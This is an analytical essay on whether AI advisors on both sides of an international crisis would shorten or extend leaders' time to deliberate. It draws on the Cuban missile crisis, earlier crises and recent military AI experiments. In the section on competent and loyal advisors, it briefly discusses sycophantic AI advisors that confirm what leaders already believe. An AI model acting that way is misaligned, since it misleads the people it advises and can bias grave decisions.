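# Decision time in international crises when both sides consult AI advisors

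## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse military and diplomatic events and propose responses. In an international crisis, leaders have to choose between courses of action that may lead to war, and they have to do so before a deadline. The question is what happens to their time for thinking when both sides consult AI advisors. An AI advisor here means an AI system that analyses a crisis and recommends options to a leader, who still makes the decision.

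The usual example of such a crisis is October 1962, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union was shipping nuclear-capable missiles to Cuba. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, nearly everyone advising President John F. Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff among them, favoured air strikes with conventional weapons. Kennedy never ordered them, and after thirteen days the two governments reached a settlement. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have made a far riskier decision if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. If he was right, anything that lengthens or shortens the time a leader has to decide in a crisis deserves attention.

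### The clock in a crisis

Political scientists include a time limit in their definition of a crisis. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of crises between states, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) count a situation as a foreign policy crisis when a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for responding to it and a high probability of military hostilities. Because the definition depends on perception, a leader who wrongly believes that an attack will come at noon still has a noon deadline. AI could therefore change the time available by changing events or by changing what leaders believe about them.

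The decision window is the time between learning of a threat and the last moment a leader can choose a response. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes that leaders facing a nuclear decision may have days or weeks, or only minutes in the case of launch on warning (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before it lands.

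Leaders don't get to spend the whole window thinking. Somebody has to work out what has happened, people have to decide whether to believe the analysis, and forces need time to carry out an order. What remains is deliberation time:

deliberation time = decision window − analysis − checking − carrying out orders

This is a simplification, since ministers start arguing long before the analysts have finished, but it helps show where AI might make a difference.

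A decision cycle is one round of observing, analysing, deciding and acting by one side. A crisis usually contains many of these cycles, and each side's action opens a new decision window for the other. A government that acts quickly can therefore leave the other less time to decide.

Escalation is a move to a more violent or more threatening level of conflict. *Back to the Brink*, by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, distinguishes vertical escalation, an increase in the intensity of fighting, from horizontal escalation, a spread to new places, times or domains. Either kind tends to lead to further escalation, because once a crisis has started, the two sides want to avoid losing for its own sake, even if the original stakes were low.

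Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Among nuclear powers it depends largely on a secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate even after absorbing an attack. A government that trusts its second strike can wait before acting. Shanahan worries about AI that could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces that best survive an attack, because a state that stopped trusting its own forces to survive would have more reason to strike early. AI used this way would shorten the time for deliberation even if no government consulted it for advice.

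### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine everything that people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. History then runs at ten times its real speed. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts roughly seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928, and its 13 days become 31 hours. Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believes that war has broken out, out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

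Taken literally, this would speed up every process tenfold, including thinking, so people would make the same choices, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point this out and offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People then have less time to understand each new development and more pressure to act on it, so serious mistakes become more likely. They argue that speeding up technology amounts to slowing down whatever does not speed up with it. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules.

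MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI advisors might help significantly, but they still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decision-making. Even if an advisor finished its analysis in a minute, a president would still need to read it, question it and discuss it with the people who have to carry out the decision.

The 31-hour figure is the length of the missile crisis divided by ten, and should not be read as a forecast. The crisis is one of many illustrations in an argument about a decade of very rapid invention. Giving analysts better computers would not make ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster, and a government that wants to wait can sometimes do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that accelerated progress would bring its own problems, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress. The part of their argument that applies to a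 single crisis is the mismatch between fast machines and slow people. How much that mismatch would shorten a crisis needs separate evidence.

### Informing, recommending and acting

AI can play three roles in a crisis. It can inform by sorting reports and estimating what they mean. It can recommend by proposing responses and predicting their consequences. It can also act within limits that people set beforehand, as a defensive system does when it fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an order.

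Informing a leader is harder to separate from recommending an action than it looks. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that AI systems in the US military increasingly determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. If a system shows a leader only three of ten possible readings of an event, it has narrowed the leader's choice without recommending anything.

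What each side believes about the role of its rival's AI also matters. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, gathered technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In one variant, the experts had intelligence that China had integrated AI deeply into its decision-making and removed humans from the process. They could no longer tell whether a given move came from a person or a program, which made Chinese intentions very hard to read.

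AI can inform, recommend or act in a crisis, and arguments about time concern different roles. The claim that AI saves time is about informing and recommending, as is the reply that checking and rivalry use up the time saved. Exchanges at machine speed, in which moves and replies come too fast for a person to judge each one, arise when AI acts. Tests of what models advise as a deadline nears are about recommending, while studies of how people handle fast AI output bear on both recommending and informing. Measures to protect time have to cover all three roles. The record of 1962 and earlier crises involves no AI, but it shows what leaders did with time when they had it.

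### How far AI had come by late 2026

The US armed forces used much of their AI for office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026. The Pentagon was then adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok that handle unclassified material, much of it in personnel, logistics and contracting.

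Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to command. It uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". It does not select or strike targets on its own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, so it has a recommending role, like the AI targeting tools of recent wars. Also in June 2026, a presidential memorandum committed the US government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes the military side of this effort as "decision dominance", which means seeing, deciding and acting faster than an adversary can respond, an advantage that two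 rivals cannot both have.

The US military was also advancing plans for AI that acts. US Army Cyber Command had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

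In civilian government, the United Arab Emirates made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. States showed the most restraint in nuclear command. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a nuclear launch. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI was almost certain to influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through the intelligence and conventional systems that feed into them.

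The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment provides a useful measurement of speed. A training squadron from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada hosted it in autumn 2025 at the squadron's site in downtown Las Vegas. Six companies and one in-house team brought AI tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The task was to produce courses of action, which are sequences of moves that meet a commander's intent. One problem was to plan an airstrike, and another was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

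Henley reported for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard. A plan is "viable", roughly, if it could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, as Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff*.

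The quality figures are much weaker evidence than they look. They compare the best of several tools with people in general, and the company behind that tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefings beforehand. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge says the people were working outside their usual training, with unclassified stand-ins for their normal data and under deliberate stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute, and the colonel considered none of the companies' six tools ready for operational use.

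The speed figures are harder to dismiss. In an earlier round of the same series, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025).

How much eighteen minutes would matter to a president depends on the crisis. It is about a thousandth of the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, but under launch on warning it could be longer than the entire decision window. The tasks also differ, because the Nellis tools searched for ways to carry out an aim that a commander had already chosen, while a leader in a crisis may need time to reconsider the aim.

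### Less time or more

One hypothesis is that AI advisors on both sides leave leaders with less deliberation time, because each government finishes its decision cycle sooner and its rival then has to reply sooner, or fears that it must. Checking the extra AI output also takes time. The competing hypothesis is that leaders have more deliberation time, because AI takes over work that used to fill the early hours or days of a crisis and leaders keep the saved time for deliberation.

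Both views have informed support. In October 2025, a Hoover Institution panel discussed how AI might stabilise a conflict between the United States and China or dangerously escalate it. Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge that AI could save valuable time on analysis, but several effects in their exercise suggested that decisions would be slower.

A slower decision does not necessarily involve longer deliberation. If a cabinet spends six extra hours establishing whether its AI advisor is reliable, it decides later, but the ministers may have had no more time to think about the crisis itself.

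An invented example shows how both hypotheses can be reasonable. Suppose a government has a window of 60 hours and needs 24 for analysis, 6 for checking and 10 for carrying out orders, which leaves its leaders 20 hours to deliberate. If an AI advisor cuts analysis to 2 hours and nothing else changes, they have 42. If the rival has an advisor too, it is ready to act sooner, which shrinks the window to 36 hours. Checking doubles to 12 hours because leaders can't assume that the advice or the incoming reports are reliable. They then have only 12 hours to deliberate, less than they had without an advisor, even though analysis still takes 2 hours. The dispute is over whether the time saved on analysis exceeds the time lost to a shorter window and longer checking.

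### Competent and loyal advisors

For most of the argument, we can assume that each AI advisor is competent and loyal to its own side. This separates the effect of speed from the effects of bad analysis or betrayal. Real systems may be less competent or less loyal than this, so evidence drawn from them needs that caveat.

Loyalty does not settle the matter, partly because it is unclear what a loyal advisor would be loyal to. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one advisor might be sycophantic and confirm what its user already believes, while another might be disagreeable enough to make the user think again. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a scholar of international relations, fears the sycophantic sort, which would return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis" (Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*). If such a system had advised a president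 who leaned towards air strikes in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, it might have produced excellent strike plans without challenging that preference.

Governments are also made up of separate bodies with different views. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect an advisor built by a defence ministry to reflect its builders' assumptions, and perhaps to recommend different actions from one built elsewhere in the same government. Such an advisor could work as the ministry intends and still bias the cabinet's decisions.

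The harder problem remains even if both advisors are candid, make no mistakes and serve the whole nation. If acting first brings a real advantage, two advisors working from the same facts will each recommend moving before the other side does. Each government might prefer that both wait, but an advisor that answers to one of them cannot promise that the other will.

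## What time allowed leaders to do in 1962 and in earlier crises

In October 1962, photo interpreters, diplomats and generals provided the analysis and advice. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, and a Soviet official took notes at Khrushchev's, so historians can follow, sometimes hour by hour, how both governments used their time.

### Washington's private week

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and interpreters studied the film the next day. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard what they had found that evening but decided to let President Kennedy sleep. He told him at 8:45 on the morning of the 16th. Kennedy called his principal advisers to a meeting at 11:45, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*.

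Hardly anyone at the meeting could check the photographs, so checking took almost no time. In *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, recalls that he examined the photographs and saw what looked like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house. He had to take the experts' word for what they showed, and he writes that virtually everyone else had the same reaction.

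Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days, so Kennedy had roughly that long to decide. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the political scientist Alexander George suggests that one of Kennedy's first decisions, to use all the time he had and let nobody hurry him, was possibly momentous. Kennedy could do this partly because the Soviets did not know he had discovered the missiles. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited him on 18 October, Kennedy did not mention the photographs.

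The group of about fifteen advisers became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council. At first they generally felt only an air strike would be enough. By 20 October Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade to keep further offensive weapons out of Cuba. He called it a quarantine because international law treats a blockade as an act of war.

In an interview that December, Kennedy said the group had worked out the policy over five or six days and that its members frequently changed their views, since every option had serious disadvantages and might end in nuclear war. One reason he gave for choosing the quarantine was that it was a minimum step, and he could still take stronger action if it failed (The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962)). After an air strike he could not have gone back to a blockade. Harold Macmillan, the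 British prime minister at the time, writes in his introduction to Robert Kennedy's book that the blockade gave the Americans a chance to prepare and the Soviet government a chance to retreat.

### Moscow's six days

Khrushchev had much less time to deliberate than Kennedy, who had taken about a week. At about seven in the evening on 22 October, Moscow time, he had his staff telephone the members of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to summon them to the Kremlin. They knew only that Kennedy was expected to say something important about Cuba, as Fursenko (2006) recounts in *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*. The meeting began at ten, four hours before Kennedy's speech, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

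For the first few hours, the Soviet leaders were guessing what Kennedy would do. The notes of their session, the National Security Archive's *Protocol No 60* (1962), run through several scenarios. Kennedy might declare a blockade or do nothing. If the Americans attacked, Moscow could say that all the equipment was Cuban and let the Cubans announce that they would respond, or it could hold back its strategic weapons and use tactical ones, the short-range nuclear weapons meant for a battlefield. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) connects the tactical option with a possible American airborne attack and describes the discussion of it as brief. The instructions for General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, were to bring his troops to combat readiness but not to use atomic weapons at first.

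About an hour before the broadcast, the US government gave Moscow the text of the speech. The Presidium adjourned and met again at ten in the morning. Fursenko gives much of the credit for that night's restraint to Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier, who calmed Khrushchev down and discredited the forceful defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky. The Soviet leaders held back even though they had only a few hours and feared an attack, which suggests that prudence doesn't always take days. Mikoyan's objections seem to have mattered a good deal, and so presumably did the news that Kennedy had chosen a blockade.

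Khrushchev's policy did change over the following days, though. On 25 October he told the Presidium to turn back a ship with "special cargo". According to the notes, he also meant to offer, when the time seemed right, to dismantle the missile installations if Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba (Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 61* (1962)). This was less than three days after the talk of tactical nuclear weapons. If the quarantine was meant to give Khrushchev time to reconsider, he used that time more or less as Kennedy hoped.

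### The last weekend

A long letter from Khrushchev reached Washington on the evening of Friday 26 October. Robert Kennedy thought it contained the beginnings of an agreement. A Soviet embassy official had also approached an American reporter, John Scali, with similar terms. The Soviet Union would remove the missiles under United Nations inspection, and the United States would lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba.

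On Saturday morning a second, more formal letter also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev dictated the new terms himself, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), although American officials suspected that other people in the Kremlin had written the letter. He had used two more days without an American attack to think of another demand.

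President Kennedy did not think the Soviet demand to remove American missiles from Turkey was unreasonable. The missiles were obsolete, and he had asked the State Department more than once to get them out. He was angry to learn that they were still there, but he did not want to withdraw them under a Soviet threat. While the ExComm argued about this, the Joint Chiefs of Staff arrived to recommend an air strike on Monday and an invasion soon afterwards. Then news came that a missile had brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

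According to Robert Kennedy, the group was at first almost unanimous that American aircraft should destroy the anti-aircraft missile sites early the next morning. The president held them back because he wanted proof that the plane had not simply crashed, and he wanted to know what would happen in Berlin and Turkey if he attacked. Later, when the group could not agree on how to answer Khrushchev, he sent Robert and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen into another room to write a different reply. They came back in 45 minutes with a draft that accepted the terms of Friday's letter and ignored Saturday's.

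That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said that if Moscow did not remove the missile bases, the United States would, and that Washington needed a commitment by the next day. He also said that the United States could not make a deal over the missiles in Turkey under pressure, but that they would be gone soon after the crisis. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw. He had probably concluded that Kennedy had run out of patience, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1962).

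Kennedy and Khrushchev settled under the shortest deadline of the thirteen days. Time pressure seems to have pushed Khrushchev to accept terms he had been holding in reserve, so it is hard to call it simply bad. But they had needed the earlier days to develop those terms. With a one-day deadline on 16 October, they would have had to choose among options that neither had worked out yet. Khrushchev did not plan to trade the missiles for a pledge not to invade Cuba until nine days later.

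### Did delay make Kennedy prudent?

President Kennedy said in the December interview that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had needed to act within a day. Robert Kennedy also thought a 24-hour decision would have been far riskier. He added that leaders do have time in most great crises, perhaps surprisingly, and ought to use it.

On Monday 22 October, shortly before his speech, President Kennedy briefed the leaders of Congress, and several of them wanted something stronger than a quarantine. Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright argued for invading Cuba. Fulbright did so even though he had opposed the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, in which CIA-trained exiles tried and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy believed that if these men had spent five days going through the options, they would probably have chosen a quarantine too.

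The senators had the same evidence as the ExComm and less time to consider it, but the shorter time may not explain why they were bolder. They had midterm elections two weeks away, they would not have to give the order, and Kennedy was telling them about a decision he had already made. Any of these could make a person bolder in a meeting. Russell and Fulbright were not then given five days to reconsider, so we don't know whether more time would have changed their minds.

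The Joint Chiefs also had days to deliberate, but they did not change their minds. On 27 October they told the president that they had always thought the blockade too weak. The next morning, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, one senior military adviser suggested attacking on Monday anyway. If delay alone made people cautious, it should have had some effect on them.

The brothers' own testimony is colored by hindsight and self-interest. Both were explaining a success, and a story in which patient discussion saved the world did them credit. Robert Kennedy's memoir is also unreliable in places. In the recordings of the first day, he wonders aloud about staging an incident to justify an invasion, which the book leaves out. Sorensen, who prepared the manuscript for publication, admitted in 1989 that he had edited out how explicit the bargain over Turkey was. The omitted remark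 about staging an incident supports the case for delay, because it shows that Robert Kennedy started out more warlike than he later let on, so his views must have shifted more during the week.

Better evidence for the general claim comes from outside the crisis. In *Crisis Management*, written for the US Defense Department, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than a hundred psychological and sociological studies and summarized them in 81 propositions about decision-making. They counted a proposition as substantiated if at least two methodologically sound studies supported it and it seemed to apply to real decisions. One substantiated proposition was that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives, are more likely to decide before they have to, and are more likely to choose wrongly. Shapiro and Gilbert advised doing everything possible to extend the time before a decision.

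Much of the research on stress and decision making comes from laboratories, where the subjects are usually students working on tasks far simpler than a president's. For that reason, George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, warns against relying on it too heavily. Stress also improves performance up to a point and then harms it, and nobody can say in advance where that point is for a given leader. In the detailed studies of real crises that George cites, decisions often stayed good or got better under pressure.

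### What the recordings add

The sociologist David Gibson studied the ExComm recordings and did not find that the group had carefully compared its options and chosen the best one. If the extra days helped, they probably helped in some other way.

Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, asks how the group chose an option when every one looked bad. A blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. If it failed, the United States might have to attack later, when the missiles were ready to fire, and some might be launched at American cities. Gibson argues that Kennedy's choice of a blockade depended on the group no longer talking about this risk. People left it out, interrupted one another, spoke vaguely or did not pursue it when someone raised it.

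Gibson's later book on the same recordings drew on more than twenty hours of tape and concentrated on about five. Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, report his finding that the group went over the options repeatedly, telling the story of each as if for the first time, until one had a bearable ending. The decision about which ships to stop was even less deliberate. The advisers could not agree what the blockade was supposed to achieve, and while they talked, ships reached the line and passed through it. Gibson thinks events overtook the advisers while they were still undecided, though writers had often taken this as calculated restraint.

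On this account, the days were useful mostly because the group needed that long to persuade itself to accept the blockade. The account also casts doubt on the idea that better analysis would have helped. An advisor that repeated the danger of operational missiles each time the blockade came up would have been doing its job well. But it might have left Kennedy with no option he could accept, or led him back to the air strike, whose one advantage was that it could happen before the missiles were ready.

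The psychologist Irving Janis read the ExComm differently from Gibson. He held it up as a group that had avoided groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too easily, but he worked from memoirs and interviews, without the recordings. Gibson's evidence is better on this point, though recordings capture only what people say in the room. If someone stops mentioning a risk, a listener can't tell from the tape whether they forgot it or decided overnight that it was worth running.

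Both Kennedys knew that having time did not guarantee a good decision. The Bay of Pigs plan had been in preparation for about a year, and the president recalled that his advisers had unanimously supported it and been wrong. Robert Kennedy thought part of the problem was that advisers were in awe of the president. He once agreed on a recommendation with a cabinet member who, minutes later, argued fervently for the opposite after working out what the president wanted to hear.

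### What could go wrong while they waited

The case against long crises is that they give accidents more time to happen. Evans and Blanton (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, call 27 October the most dangerous 24 hours of the crisis, with flashpoints involving nuclear weapons over Siberia, at the quarantine line and in Cuba itself.

Soviet officers in Cuba fired the missile that brought down Anderson's plane without permission from Moscow. The American government had more or less planned to bomb the launch site if this happened, and Kennedy had to stop the attack.

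The incident over Siberia began when Captain Charles Maultsby was flying another U-2 on a routine mission from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, but he got home. When Kennedy heard, he said there was always some son of a bitch who didn't get the word.

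American destroyers at the quarantine line were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the crew apparently never heard. They had been out of touch with Moscow, the batteries were running down, and the heat inside was severe. The Americans did not know that B-59 also carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war might have broken out above them and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff and Savitsky's equal in rank, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

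Orlov told this story decades later, and other veterans of the flotilla have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. Even in a milder version, the situation was dangerous. Savitsky had minutes to decide and no news, and discussion in the White House could not have helped him. The longer the leaders took, the longer he and others like him stayed in that position.

It is easy to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that each day of a crisis carries a 1% chance of an accident that leads to disaster, independently of the other days. The chance of getting through one day is 0.99, so the chance of disaster over *n* days is

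1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 12% for thirteen days and about 1.3% for 1.3 days, roughly the 31 hours of the accelerated missile crisis in MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment. On this model, a fast crisis carries about one-ninth the risk, and leaders would have to make much worse decisions in the shorter crisis to cancel out this advantage.

The 1% figure is invented. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster in 1962 at "between 1 out of 3 and even", as Allison reports in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If that risk had been spread evenly over the thirteen days, it would have been 3% to 5% a day, and a 31-hour crisis would have carried a total risk of 4% to 7%. But Kennedy's odds cover deliberate decisions to fight as well as accidents, and a shorter crisis might well make deliberate decisions to fight more likely.

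The bigger problem is the assumption that the risk of an accident depends on how many days a crisis lasts. If each interception, reconnaissance flight or change of alert level carries the 1% risk instead, thirteen moves carry a 12% risk whether they take two weeks or an afternoon, so a fast crisis is no safer than a slow one. If rushing makes each move twice as dangerous, the total rises to about 23%.

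The dangers of 27 October came partly from waiting and partly from acting. Maultsby's was a scheduled flight, of the routine kind that continues while governments are busy with something else. B-59 was in trouble because the navy was chasing it, but the condition of its batteries and crew also worsened by the hour. Anderson died on a mission that Washington had ordered to keep watching the sites, which could count as either waiting or acting.

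Some days of the crisis were more dangerous than others. From 16 to 22 October Kennedy deliberated in secret, and American and Soviet forces were not yet facing each other at sea. Most of the exposure came in the six days after his speech. At 1% a day, six days carry a risk of about 6%. The period that did most to move Washington from an air strike to a quarantine therefore also had the lowest risk of an accident. A future government might not get a week of secrecy like that. A rival whose AI advisor scanned for unusual activity might work out from the traffic, the cancelled trips and the lights on at the defence ministry that a crisis was under way.

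Long crises also wear people out. Sorensen wrote that during the missile crisis he had seen how fatigue could numb the good sense of normally articulate men. In 1984 a senior official of the Kennedy administration told George that two important members of the advisory group had been unable to cope with the stress and had become quite passive. Others took over their duties.

### When the news travelled by ship

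The missile crisis is a single case that ended well, so it cannot show what would have happened if it had moved faster or slower. Earlier crises moved at different speeds, which allows some comparison, but they also differed in many other ways.

In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. The news took nearly three weeks to reach London. The British government was furious, sent troops to Canada and drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. Prince Albert, who was dying, softened the draft so that the Americans could say their captain had acted without orders. The message took more than two weeks to reach Washington, where the British minister gave the US government seven days to answer. On 26 December, Abraham Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the envoys.

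By then the seizure was almost seven weeks old. Northern newspapers had at first treated the captain as a hero, but the excitement had had time to wear off. A telegraph cable under the Atlantic had worked for a few weeks in 1858 and then failed. Had it still been working, London and Washington could have exchanged their first reactions within a day or two, while one was angry and the other enthusiastic, and Albert might not have had time to edit the British response.

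Lincoln might have given way anyway, since he was already fighting one war and could not risk another against the strongest navy in the world. Slow news has also led to fighting. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after a minister in London announced that Britain would suspend trade restrictions that were one of the main American grievances. The war's last major battle, at New Orleans, took place about two weeks after the peace treaty was signed.

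Steury (2004) reviews *Under the Wire*, David Paull Nickles's history of how the telegraph changed diplomacy. Messages that had taken weeks or months now took less than a day. Foreign ministries began to direct their ambassadors closely, and the public began to form opinions while a crisis was still going on. Diplomats looked back with some longing on the days and weeks governments had spent waiting for each other's letters, when tempers could cool. Steury, a historian at the CIA, likes the book but suspects that Nickles gave too much weight to the diplomats' complaints. Diplomats adjusted, and telegrams were expensive and often garbled. The US secretary of state's first coded transatlantic telegram, sent in 1866, cost three times his annual salary.

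### July 1914

Steury's main objection is that July 1914, the standard example of a crisis that moved too fast, did not move too fast. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June. Vienna took more than three weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, and did not declare war until 28 July. By the standards of 1962, Austria-Hungary had plenty of time. Even warnings sent by letter reached Washington before Austria declared war. An American vice-consul in Budapest, under orders to save money, mailed them on 13 July, and they arrived on 27 July.

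Vienna's leaders spent the weeks before their ultimatum to Serbia preparing for war, with little thought of reconsidering it. They obtained a promise of German support, overcame the Hungarian prime minister's doubts, and waited for the French president to finish a visit to Russia so that the two allies could not easily coordinate a reply. They then gave Serbia 48 hours to respond. The other governments had to do most of their thinking about a general war in the last week of July 1914, after Vienna had used up the spare time. In October 1962 Washington also deliberated before surprising its rival, but its first step left Moscow some time to think.

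In the last week of July 1914, some leaders had second thoughts about war. On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that with Vienna's moral victory "every reason for war drops away". Two days later his chancellor urged Austria to accept mediation, while the chief of his general staff urged Vienna to mobilise at once. Both messages went by telegraph, so faster communication helped the general as much as the chancellor.

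In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) tried to measure the time pressure that the people involved felt. He studied the diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany and Russia using content analysis, in which coders count statements of a given kind, such as references to time as a factor in a decision. He divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text and compared the frequencies up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August.

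In a later summary quoted by George, Holsti found that as stress rose, time pressure became more important in policy-making and leaders focused more on immediate consequences than on distant ones. They came to see their own and their allies' alternatives as few and shrinking, but their enemies as still relatively free to choose. By that reasoning, the enemy could stop the war and they could not, and George reports that they felt less and less responsible for what they did.

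Leaders may say they have no choice as an excuse. Holsti considered this and found that documents meant only for a government's own circle did not differ materially from the rest. Some of the constraint was also real. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to send the army only east, his chief of staff said this was impossible because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

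Holsti also studied October 1962 and found a different pattern from 1914. American leaders also felt pressed for time, but they still saw several options, tried to slow the pace, and wanted to leave Khrushchev a way out. Two crises are too few to show that the perception of alternatives decided the outcome. The leaders of 1962 knew what nuclear weapons could do, and Kennedy had recently read a history of how Europe stumbled into war in 1914, so they might have behaved differently from the earlier leaders even with the same amount of time.

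In a footnote, Holsti asks whether war would have come in 1914 if the powers had been able to delay their responses. He points out that they were able to, because no army could destroy another's ability to hit back with a single quick blow. But in the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could strike such a blow and meant to do so. Holsti concludes that being able to wait is unlikely to help unless leaders expect to gain more by waiting than by acting, and believe that the other side sees it the same way. An AI advisor that saved Vienna or Berlin several days of staff work would not have changed either of these beliefs just by saving time. It might have changed them by showing that no enemy could win with a sudden strike, if leaders had been willing to believe it.

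### The slow messages of 1962 and the hotline

Kennedy valued his five days, but in the same interview he complained about how slowly governments communicate. After he met Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, the State Department took many weeks to answer a Soviet note because it had to agree on every word with the British, the French and the Germans. He said that "you can wait while the world collapses" if a president does not push.

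Messages between the two leaders were slow even at the height of the missile crisis. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington, including translation, coding and transmission. Dobrynin later recalled that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. These delays gave neither leader useful time to deliberate, because the sender could not reconsider a letter in transit and the recipient had not yet read it. They also meant that Khrushchev's second letter arrived before Washington had answered the first, and the ExComm spent much of Saturday arguing about which one counted.

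Because Khrushchev feared an invasion, the Presidium had Soviet radio broadcast his letter on 27 October instead of waiting for translation and the telegraph, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *As Seen by the US*. The broadcast made public his demand that the US remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy then had to consider how any concession would look to the Turks and the rest of NATO, and he eventually made it privately through his brother.

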